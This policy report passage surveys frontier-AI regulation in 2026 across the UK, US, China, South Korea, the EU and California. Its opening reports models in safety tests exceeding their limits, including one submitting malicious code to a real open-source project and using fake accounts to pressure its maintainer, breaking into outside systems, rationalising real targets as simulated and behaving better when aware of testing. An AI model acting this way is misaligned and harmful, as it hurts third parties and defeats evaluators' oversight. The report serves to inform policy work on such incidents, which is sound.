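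The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks*. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge through a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software the target relies on. It submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer into accepting it. The attempts failed. The institute wrote in its technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog, that to the best of its knowledge they did no real-world harm.

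The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had begun up to three days earlier. Similar accidents had happened in the companies' own testing that summer. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real computer systems from a misconfigured test.

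The institute then investigated why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation, ran the model in it again, and studied its actions and written reasoning. They also asked it about the limits of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies did the same, though less often.

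The targets in the replay were simulated, as the model believed. But Mythos 5 had bad reasons for believing this, and in July the same kind of reasoning led it to attack a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers not to excuse bad behaviour because a model wrote that it thought it was in a test.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, and their output more often mentioned that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. If awareness explains much of it, the newer models may behave worse with customers than they did in the replays.

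The government responded mostly by making changes at its own testing institute, which improved its monitoring and the sandboxes meant to contain models under test (AISI, 2026). Narayan said the government would consider requiring tests before deployment if existing mechanisms failed, according to UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?*. No British law required the developers to act, but Anthropic carried out its own investigation.

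### Washington asks the companies to wait

In September 2026 the institute lost early access to some models because the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share them with it until American agencies had tested them. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September. Politico broke the story. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. This was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

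A senior American official told Politico that these were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record of typically testing models before release. The official may have meant only that American agencies should test them first. The British testers did not get to examine the models before launch.

The request was not a law either. The companies could have refused it, but that would have strained their relations with Washington somewhat, and they had no legal duty to Britain that gave them a reason to refuse. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters asked the administration and both companies for comment but got no immediate reply, according to its report in the Straits Times, *US reverses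 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A month later the institute was testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch, so at least OpenAI had resumed early access.

### The bill that never came

Labour had promised to replace this arrangement with a law. Before the 2024 election its technology spokesman, Peter Kyle, talked of compelling companies to share their test results. Silicon UK quoted him as saying, "We need to make sure that that development is done safely." The party's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour won, but in the King's Speech of July 2024, which set out its plans for new laws, the government said only that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation".

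The government soon scaled back its promise. In November 2024 it still intended to write the institute into law, but the science minister, Patrick Vallance, told a parliamentary committee that testing itself might remain voluntary (Hersey, *Voluntary approach to AI safety testing could stay, UK science minister says*, 2024). A law that gave the institute no right to see models would have made it harder to abolish but no more powerful. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the minister who replied began with economic growth and new sites for data centres (Parallel Parliament, *AI safety*, 2025). The government has not published a bill.

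Pressure for a dedicated AI bill grew in the autumn of 2026. A parliamentary committee called for one in September. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has a Labour chair and a Labour majority, listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. It wanted legal powers for access to models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release and compulsory reporting of incidents. It also wanted a power to stop a deployment, and stronger safeguards for models with published weights.

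Prime Minister Andy Burnham sought an international agreement first. On 30 November he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finished, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

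On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), told the Doha Forum that developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models, including those with published weights, before commercial release. She compared this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. She said the world spends more than £2 trillion a year on AI, while Britain's institute gets £80 million.

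The following day, the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a law in a BBC interview. He argued that frontier models come first from the United States and then, after a delay, from China, so a British law could do little to slow them. "This is not something any one country could pass a law for," he said (Faisal, 2026, *UK Rejects New Law to Slow Frontier AI*). He also feared that companies would withhold their best models in response, leaving Britain without the tools it needs to defend itself against the dangers the law was meant to address.

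The first argument is strong against a law meant to slow AI down, but weaker against the law on testing that Metreweli and the committee wanted. Britain would not need to control development in California to set conditions for selling a model in London. The committee accepted that most advanced developers are outside British jurisdiction, and wanted an international convention as well as domestic law. Its members also made an economic argument for a law, saying that people and businesses will not adopt AI they do not trust and that the year's incidents had damaged that trust.

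The fear of losing access is harder to dismiss, and the events of September support both sides. They show, as the committee argued, that voluntary access can disappear without warning. But if British law had made early testing a condition of sale, a company that honoured Washington's request would have had to delay its British launch to obey both governments, which is the outcome Reynolds wants to avoid. How often this would happen depends on how much the companies value the British market and how Washington behaves, and British ministers control neither. The risk is much smaller for some of the committee's other proposals. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, would not delay a launch, and Reynolds's reasons give little ground for rejecting it.

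## China's filing before release and South Korea's safety duties

China has required companies to file generative AI services with the state since August 2023, and in practice a company cannot open a chatbot to the public until its filing has gone through. No British or American law imposes such a requirement. But Chinese regulators wrote the rule to control what chatbots say, and the accompanying tests do not measure whether a model can break into a network or help someone build a weapon.

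### Who has to file

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content, published the *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* in April 2023, a few weeks after the letter calling for a pause. Article 6 would have required companies to submit a security assessment before using any generative AI product to serve the public (English text from ETO AGORA). The final Interim Measures are narrower. Article 17 requires an assessment and a filing only from services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities", as quoted by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023).

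The draft took that phrase from rules, older than ChatGPT, on internet services through which opinions can spread or people can organise. Officials apply it broadly, and it ordinarily covers a chatbot open to everyone. This history suggests that China was not responding to the warnings of 2023, although the timing fits. The CAC extended a system of content control to a new product, whereas the warnings were about weapons, hacking and loss of control.

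The Measures cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. According to the Library of Congress (2023), they expressly exclude the development and use of generative AI that does not serve that public. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally without filing. There is no compute threshold, so even a small company with a modest public chatbot has to file.

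The final Article 17 omits the word "before", which was in the draft. Companies still wait for approval before release. Baidu opened its chatbot Ernie Bot to the general public on 31 August 2023, once it had approval. A company files through the cyberspace authority where it is based, and the CAC announces the services that have completed the national procedure. Developers whose product only calls a model that another company has already filed go through a lighter registration with the local authority.

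In February 2026 Beijing officials said that the average filing time had fallen to two months and that 216 models had completed filing in the city, according to GMT8Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Nationally, 748 services had filed by the end of 2025, 446 of them during that year, according to CAC figures reported in MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The regulator added 48 in January and February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026)), and Digital Policy Alert counts another 72 in March and April. By the end of April the total was 868 services, plus 530 registered applications. The announcements list only services that completed filing, so outsiders cannot tell how many the authorities refused or sent back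 for changes.

### What the security assessment tests

Companies and officials can base the assessment on a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025 and lists 31 risks. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so some companies helped write the standard that can be used to assess them.

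| Group of risks | Number | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | inciting subversion, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | copying protected works, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of people's rights | 7 | defamation, loss of privacy, harm to health | 20 |
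| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | grossly wrong or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

The test of the model's answers has four steps:

1. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions likely to provoke a bad answer, and updates them at least once a month. The minimums in the table account for 1,130 of these, and the company can distribute the rest as it likes.
2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and has people check the answers, then does the same with software. Both times, at least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
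3. From a separate bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, it tries at least 300. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. From another bank of at least 500 questions that the model should answer, it again tries at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5%.

The fourth step stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids all political topics. Its question bank must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, and the model is supposed to answer the questions acceptably.

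The company must also sample its training data. If more than 5% of the content from a source is illegal or harmful by the standard's definition, the company may not train on that source.

The list of 31 risks does not mention hacking, biological or chemical weapons, or a model's escape from human control. An official could place bomb-making instructions under terrorism, or under a catch-all item for other illegal content. But the assessors would still only be reading the model's answers to questions, whereas Britain's testers give a model tools and a network to attack. A model could answer all 1,000 sampled questions acceptably and still be able to take over that network.

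The pass marks also suit offensive speech better than dangerous knowledge. If a model refuses a forbidden request 95% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 14 times has a 51% chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14). A regulator can tolerate that risk for embarrassing remarks, but even one complete answer about making a pathogen may be unacceptable.

The standard does contain some ordinary security rules, such as requiring developers to check their models for hidden backdoors and to keep training systems separate from those that serve customers. After an important update, the company must reassess the model in-house. CSET questions how far the authorities can enforce the stricter requirements, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they replace their models.

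China's filing duty does better than anything Washington or London had tried by 2025 on three of the four questions that apply to every measure here. It binds companies, it takes effect before launch, and the authorities have used it hundreds of times. It shows that a large AI industry can operate under a pre-release check that takes about two months. It is much weaker evidence that a government can check for dangerous abilities in that time, because the Chinese check is mostly for other things.

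### Frontier risk in newer Chinese policy

Chinese officials discuss the dangers raised in the Western warnings in documents that are not binding on developers. China's cybersecurity standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024, and officials revised it a year later. The framework covers the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as well as AI that escapes human control. The precautions it recommends to developers are voluntary.

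An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, added AI to the law for the first time. One article commits the state to supporting research and computing power and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. Regulators could base a rule for frontier models on this article, but it sets no threshold and requires no test.

China's binding rules are organized by type of service. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the law firm Han Kun, 解, 任 and 周 (2026) trace the rules from recommendation algorithms in 2022, through synthetic media, to human-like interactive services in 2026. They judge that the system has largely taken shape. If they are right, a Chinese rule triggered by what a model can do would depart from the existing approach.

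This matters most for models with published weights. Moonshot, a Beijing company, has to file its Kimi chatbot, but the Measures probably do not cover publishing a model's weights unless someone also uses the model to serve the mainland public. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights are public, completed one of the simulated network attacks that British testers use, TechInformed reported. Nothing in the filing test would have warned Chinese officials of this ability, and nobody can recall copies of the weights.

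### The talks with Washington

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and the two governments opened a new dialogue on the subject in September 2026. At talks in New York the weekend before President Xi Jinping's state visit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's commerce ministry called the talks the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*).

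The visit produced two written commitments, which the governments published in nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The countries set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for the technology, while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese text. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups might keep disputes from escalating.

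Neither text defines an incident. As of 3 October, Washington was still only planning to propose the system, according to the headline of Brown (2026), *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. Bessent described part of the American plan on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. He wanted the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to alert each other quickly to serious incidents. There was no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

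A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel, what an alert had to cover or what the other side should do when it received one. China's public summary did not mention testing before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who compared the channel with the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow in the Cold War. He warned that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical accident for an attack. The worry was realistic, because models under test had broken into outsiders' systems that summer.

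Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The account mentions neither the incident channel nor a new round of the dialogue. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would be the most concrete promise of the autumn, but it rests on his spoken account and does not appear in Xinhua's. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed on minimum guardrails and that Washington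 had tightened its limits on advanced chips for China just before they met.

The two governments' only written agreements are to talk and to set up a channel. Neither agreement puts a duty on a developer or affects a release. The channel could still help when something goes wrong, but a government can pass on only the incidents it hears about, so the channel's usefulness will depend on what each country requires its developers to report.

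### South Korea's threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, does single out the most powerful models. Most of the Act deals with other things, such as labels on AI-generated content and the use of AI in medicine, hiring and lending. Article 32 applies to systems above a compute threshold, and their developers have three duties:

- to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life cycle;
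- to set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents;
- to submit the results of this work to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same as Biden's order and ten times the European Union's. By the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, a model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

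A model that passes the compute threshold falls under the duties only if it also uses the most advanced technology of its day and its risks could widely and seriously affect life, physical safety or basic rights. These extra conditions exempt models that are large but harmless. They also make the threshold much less useful as an early warning, since a developer can argue for a long time about whether a risk is serious. When the Act took effect, the science ministry said that no model, Korean or foreign, met all the conditions.

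A covered developer would have to start managing risks during development, before the model is released. But the Act does not require the minister's approval before launch, and no official has to test the model. After launch, the ministry can order a company to stop or correct any violation it finds, and a company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, about $20,000. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, who submits the safety results for them.

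The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, which ends in late January 2027. Even after that, a fine would hardly matter to a company that can pay for 10^26 operations. An order to stop would be a more serious threat to a service with many Korean customers, but the ministry would first have to decide that the model was covered.

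## The European Union's notification and evaluation duties

The European Union's AI Act, like South Korea's, identifies powerful models by their training compute, but its threshold is ten times lower and its fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers of these models must notify the European Commission (the EU's executive), test the models, and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

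### How general-purpose models came into the Act

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI by its use, with strict rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring and medical devices, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators added one during the negotiations. The Parliament settled its position on 14 June 2023, and its negotiators reached an informal agreement with the member states on 9 December, according to European Sources Online. A few weeks earlier, France, Germany and Italy had argued that developers of general-purpose models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct.

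The Act's chapter on models was partly a response to the warnings of 2023, though the Act as a whole was not. In September 2023 the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction in her annual speech to the European Parliament. The chapter's central term is "systemic risk", which the Commission explains as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, give examples of this risk that match the warnings, such as models that copy themselves and lower barriers to making weapons.

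The model rules apply in stages:

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for newly released models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce the duties and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

For a year, then, developers had legal duties that nobody could punish them for neglecting.

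In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The enforcement date for the rules on AI models did not change, as Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported.

### The threshold and the notice

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10^25 operations.

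The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when the model passes the threshold or when "it becomes known that it will be met", whichever comes first, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. A company has to reserve computing power well ahead, according to *Recital 112*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, so it usually knows before training begins that a run will pass 10^25. The Commission can therefore receive the notice months before a release. The notice only has to include information showing that the model has met the threshold, so officials learn that a powerful model is coming but not what it can do.

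A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, and the model stays covered if the Commission finds the arguments too weak. In South Korea, by contrast, a model above the threshold is covered only if it meets further conditions.

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody has reported it or if it falls below the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can prompt it to do so. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

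### What the developer must do about the risk

A covered developer has four further duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, or red-teaming;
- to assess and reduce systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, release or use;
- to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay";
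- to protect the model, and the hardware it runs on, against attack.

Unlike Biden's executive order, the Act requires companies to do this testing. Companies run the tests themselves, however, and Article 55 sets no pass mark or deadline. Recital 114 calls for evaluation, particularly before a model first goes on the market, but recitals only guide how courts read the articles. Most of the practical detail is in a separate document.

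### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for the Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author of the 2023 list of demands, chaired one of the groups that worked on the code's safety rules. The code has chapters on transparency and copyright for general-purpose models generally, and a Safety and Security chapter for models with systemic risk.

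A company that signs this chapter first writes a framework for assessing and limiting risk across all its covered models. It must define in advance the level of risk it would accept. It must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If the company finds a model's risk unacceptable, it must not release it. These duties go little further than the Seoul commitments, except that the AI Office sees the full framework and can question it.

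For each model, the company then writes a model report that explains why it judges the risk acceptable and gives its evaluation results. It must submit the report to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. If it is acting in good faith and supplies a shorter interim report, it can deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. The Office may therefore get its first full account of a model on the day of release or afterwards. The code's deadline does not fix the late reporting that Bengio and colleagues had criticised, though the earlier notice gives officials time to ask their own questions.

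Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model. The code exempts a company if its model is no riskier than a comparable one whose risks are already well understood, or if it searched early for suitable evaluators and found none. Article 55 does not mention outside evaluators, so a company that has not signed the code could argue that it doesn't need them. The Commission considers them a "key element" of assessing risk. In July 2026 it consulted experts from 19 organisations on a way to score evaluators for skill and independence, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, an evaluator should be free of managerial, financial or operational influence from the company whose model it tests.

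The code also turns "without undue delay" into deadlines, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

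Updates follow at least every four weeks until the company has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

Signing the code is voluntary. By the beginning of August 2025, 26 companies had signed, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the first list.

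Meta still has all the duties in Article 55. A signatory can cite the code to show how it meets them, while a company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way. But in the text of the Omnibus, the Council of the European Union (2026) and the Parliament state that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory is obeying the law. They also removed the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act. The main benefits of signing are therefore predictability and some credit when the Commission sets a fine, because it must take the company's commitments under the code into account.

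### A worked example

Suppose a company has signed the code and plans to train a model with 4.5 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so the run passes 10^25 operations after about 14 and a half days and ends after 65 days. The company approves the plan on 1 February 2027, starts training on 1 March and wants to release the model in Europe on 1 July.

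| Date in 2027 | What happens or falls due | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February | The company knows that the run will pass 10^25 | |
| 15 February | Last day to notify the Commission | Act |
| 15 March | The run passes 10^25. If the company gave notice on 15 February, it must also have its framework ready, four weeks later | Code |
| 22 March | Last day to send the AI Office that framework, five business days later | Code |
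| 5 May | Training ends | |
| 1 July | Release, with evaluations done and the model report due | Act and code |
| About 22 July | Last day for the full report, if the AI Office accepts an interim one | Code |

The notice is due a month before the company crosses the threshold. If the company had planned a smaller run and decided on 15 March to keep training past 10^25, the notice would be due on 29 March. For a company that has not signed the code, the notice would be the only item in the table with a fixed date.

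The release can go ahead on 1 July whether or not the Commission has replied, because Article 52 sets no deadline for a reply and imposes no waiting period. A company that released the model without evaluating it would be breaking the law, but the product would stay on sale until the Commission acted. A developer can avoid these duties if neither it nor anyone else supplies the model in the EU.

### What the Commission can do to a developer

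The Commission has increasingly strong powers over models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if that information is insufficient or if the office is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model to do this, including its source code. Under Article 93 the Commission can tell the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw it from the market.

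Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. This may be right, because Article 92 does not specify when in a model's life an evaluation must happen. But an evaluation does not suspend a launch, and the developer controls the launch date.

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The 3% limit applies above a turnover of €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Grounds for a fine include ignoring a request for information, answering it misleadingly, and refusing access for an evaluation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court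 of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office tougher powers over chatbots and other systems that companies build on their own models. The Office can now inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties until the company complies. These powers cover the finished system, not the duties in Article 55, and they do not allow inspections outside the EU, such as at a laboratory in California.

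### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers took effect less than two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) recounts a complaint from Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. Euractiv, a news site on EU affairs, reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the Act. Both accounts may be true if the notice came after the post, but outsiders cannot easily check this because incident reports are confidential.

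On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. It asked developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor a model's use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies that received the safety questions, but said some developers had received none because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

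The requests were the mildest the Office could have sent. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, says each was titled "Simple request for information". Under the Omnibus's rules for products, a company may decline to answer a simple request but faces a fine if it answers falsely. For models, Euractiv reported that companies are legally required to answer, but that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering. Mätzler had found the Office very cooperative before August, and thought the requests showed that it now expected companies to be prepared. By then the Office had also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers.

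OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the AI Office documents about their models' break-ins that summer. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies. The Commission later confirmed their names and described the questions in its *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. It asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel's independent scientists, whom the Commission had appointed in June, contributed some of the questions.

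In November the Commission asked for more, including information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any fines, formal model evaluations, or orders to withdraw a model. Its account of the November meeting does not include the number of notifications it has received or mention access to Anthropic's Mythos models, whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments that spring. If Anthropic supplies a Mythos model to customers in the EU, the AI Office can demand access for an evaluation and fine the company if it refuses.

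The rules are less clear for a model that its developer does not release. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can count as on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The Act exempts some purely internal uses, but not when the model has systemic risk. The Act may still not apply to a developer that runs such a model only inside its American offices.

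### The objections

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to postpone the Act's main duties for two years. They argued that the rules were unclear and would hurt European competitiveness. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that there would be no pause. Mistral signed the code although it had asked for the delay. The Omnibus later gave the companies much of the delay they wanted for high-risk systems, but not for models.

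Meta objected to the code itself. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He had a point about at least the provisions on outside evaluators, since the article they are supposed to implement does not mention such evaluators. The Commission answered that companies were free not to sign but would have to prove their compliance in other ways and could expect closer scrutiny. Google signed but warned that the rules might slow approvals and expose trade secrets. The concern about trade secrets is more realistic, because the Act does not require models to be approved, while the Office receives unredacted safety documents and companies have to trust it to obey the Act's confidentiality rules.

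The incidents of 2026 led to a more serious legal objection. Article 2(8), as worded in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers told reporters that this exemption put the summer's accidents outside the Commission's authority because they happened during tests. Virkkunen maintained that the Act was adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

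The exemption covers models that have not yet gone on the market, so it does not help a company whose escaped model was already on sale. For unreleased models the text is less clear. Article 55 covers risks that may stem from a model's "development", and Article 52 can require a notice before training has begun. Both would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release. A defence lawyer could reply that the duty to reduce risk starts only at release, even though it then covers what the company did during development. On that reading, a company whose model escaped during testing and never went on sale would not have breached Article 55. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for deliberate trials of a system outside the laboratory, which hardly describes an escape. The Court of Justice would make the final decision, but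 it can rule only if someone brings a case.

Campaigners, by contrast, want the Commission to enforce the rules more strongly. In November the Future Society, two other nonprofits, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to go beyond information requests and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check figures such as training compute and test results. They are right that the Office depends on developers to report training runs and to supply evaluations that they ran or commissioned themselves.

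The Omnibus calls on the Commission to give the AI Office enough permanent staff with technical expertise. The Office is also considering evaluators who would work inside a developer for long periods, with much the same access as employees to unreleased models, staff and incident records. It has invited experts to a workshop on the idea in January 2027. The European Commission's *Call for participants* lists open questions, including how long the evaluators should stay, who would grade them, and on what grounds a company could delay or black out their findings.

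## California and New York: disclosure and incident reports

California and New York enacted the first American statutes on frontier models. California passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and New York passed its RAISE Act that December. Like the EU's AI Act, these laws require developers to write down how they handle the most serious risks and to report some incidents. They do not give the states the right to test a model or delay its release. California's law matters well beyond the state because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there.

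### The bill Newsom vetoed

California's legislature had first passed a much stronger bill. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form it covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. A developer would have had to:

- write a safety protocol before training, protect the model against theft, and be able to shut down every copy under its control;
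- test before release whether the model could cause or help cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- keep the model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of such harm;
- hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

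Under the bill, the developer would have judged the risk itself, and the attorney general could have sued it for judging badly. No official would have approved a release in advance, unlike under the licence that Sam Altman had described to the Senate. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model that only just passed the cost threshold, 10% would have been about $10 million.

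Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, as did more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. After winning some amendments, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. Eight of California's members of Congress also opposed the bill. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls their intervention unusual.

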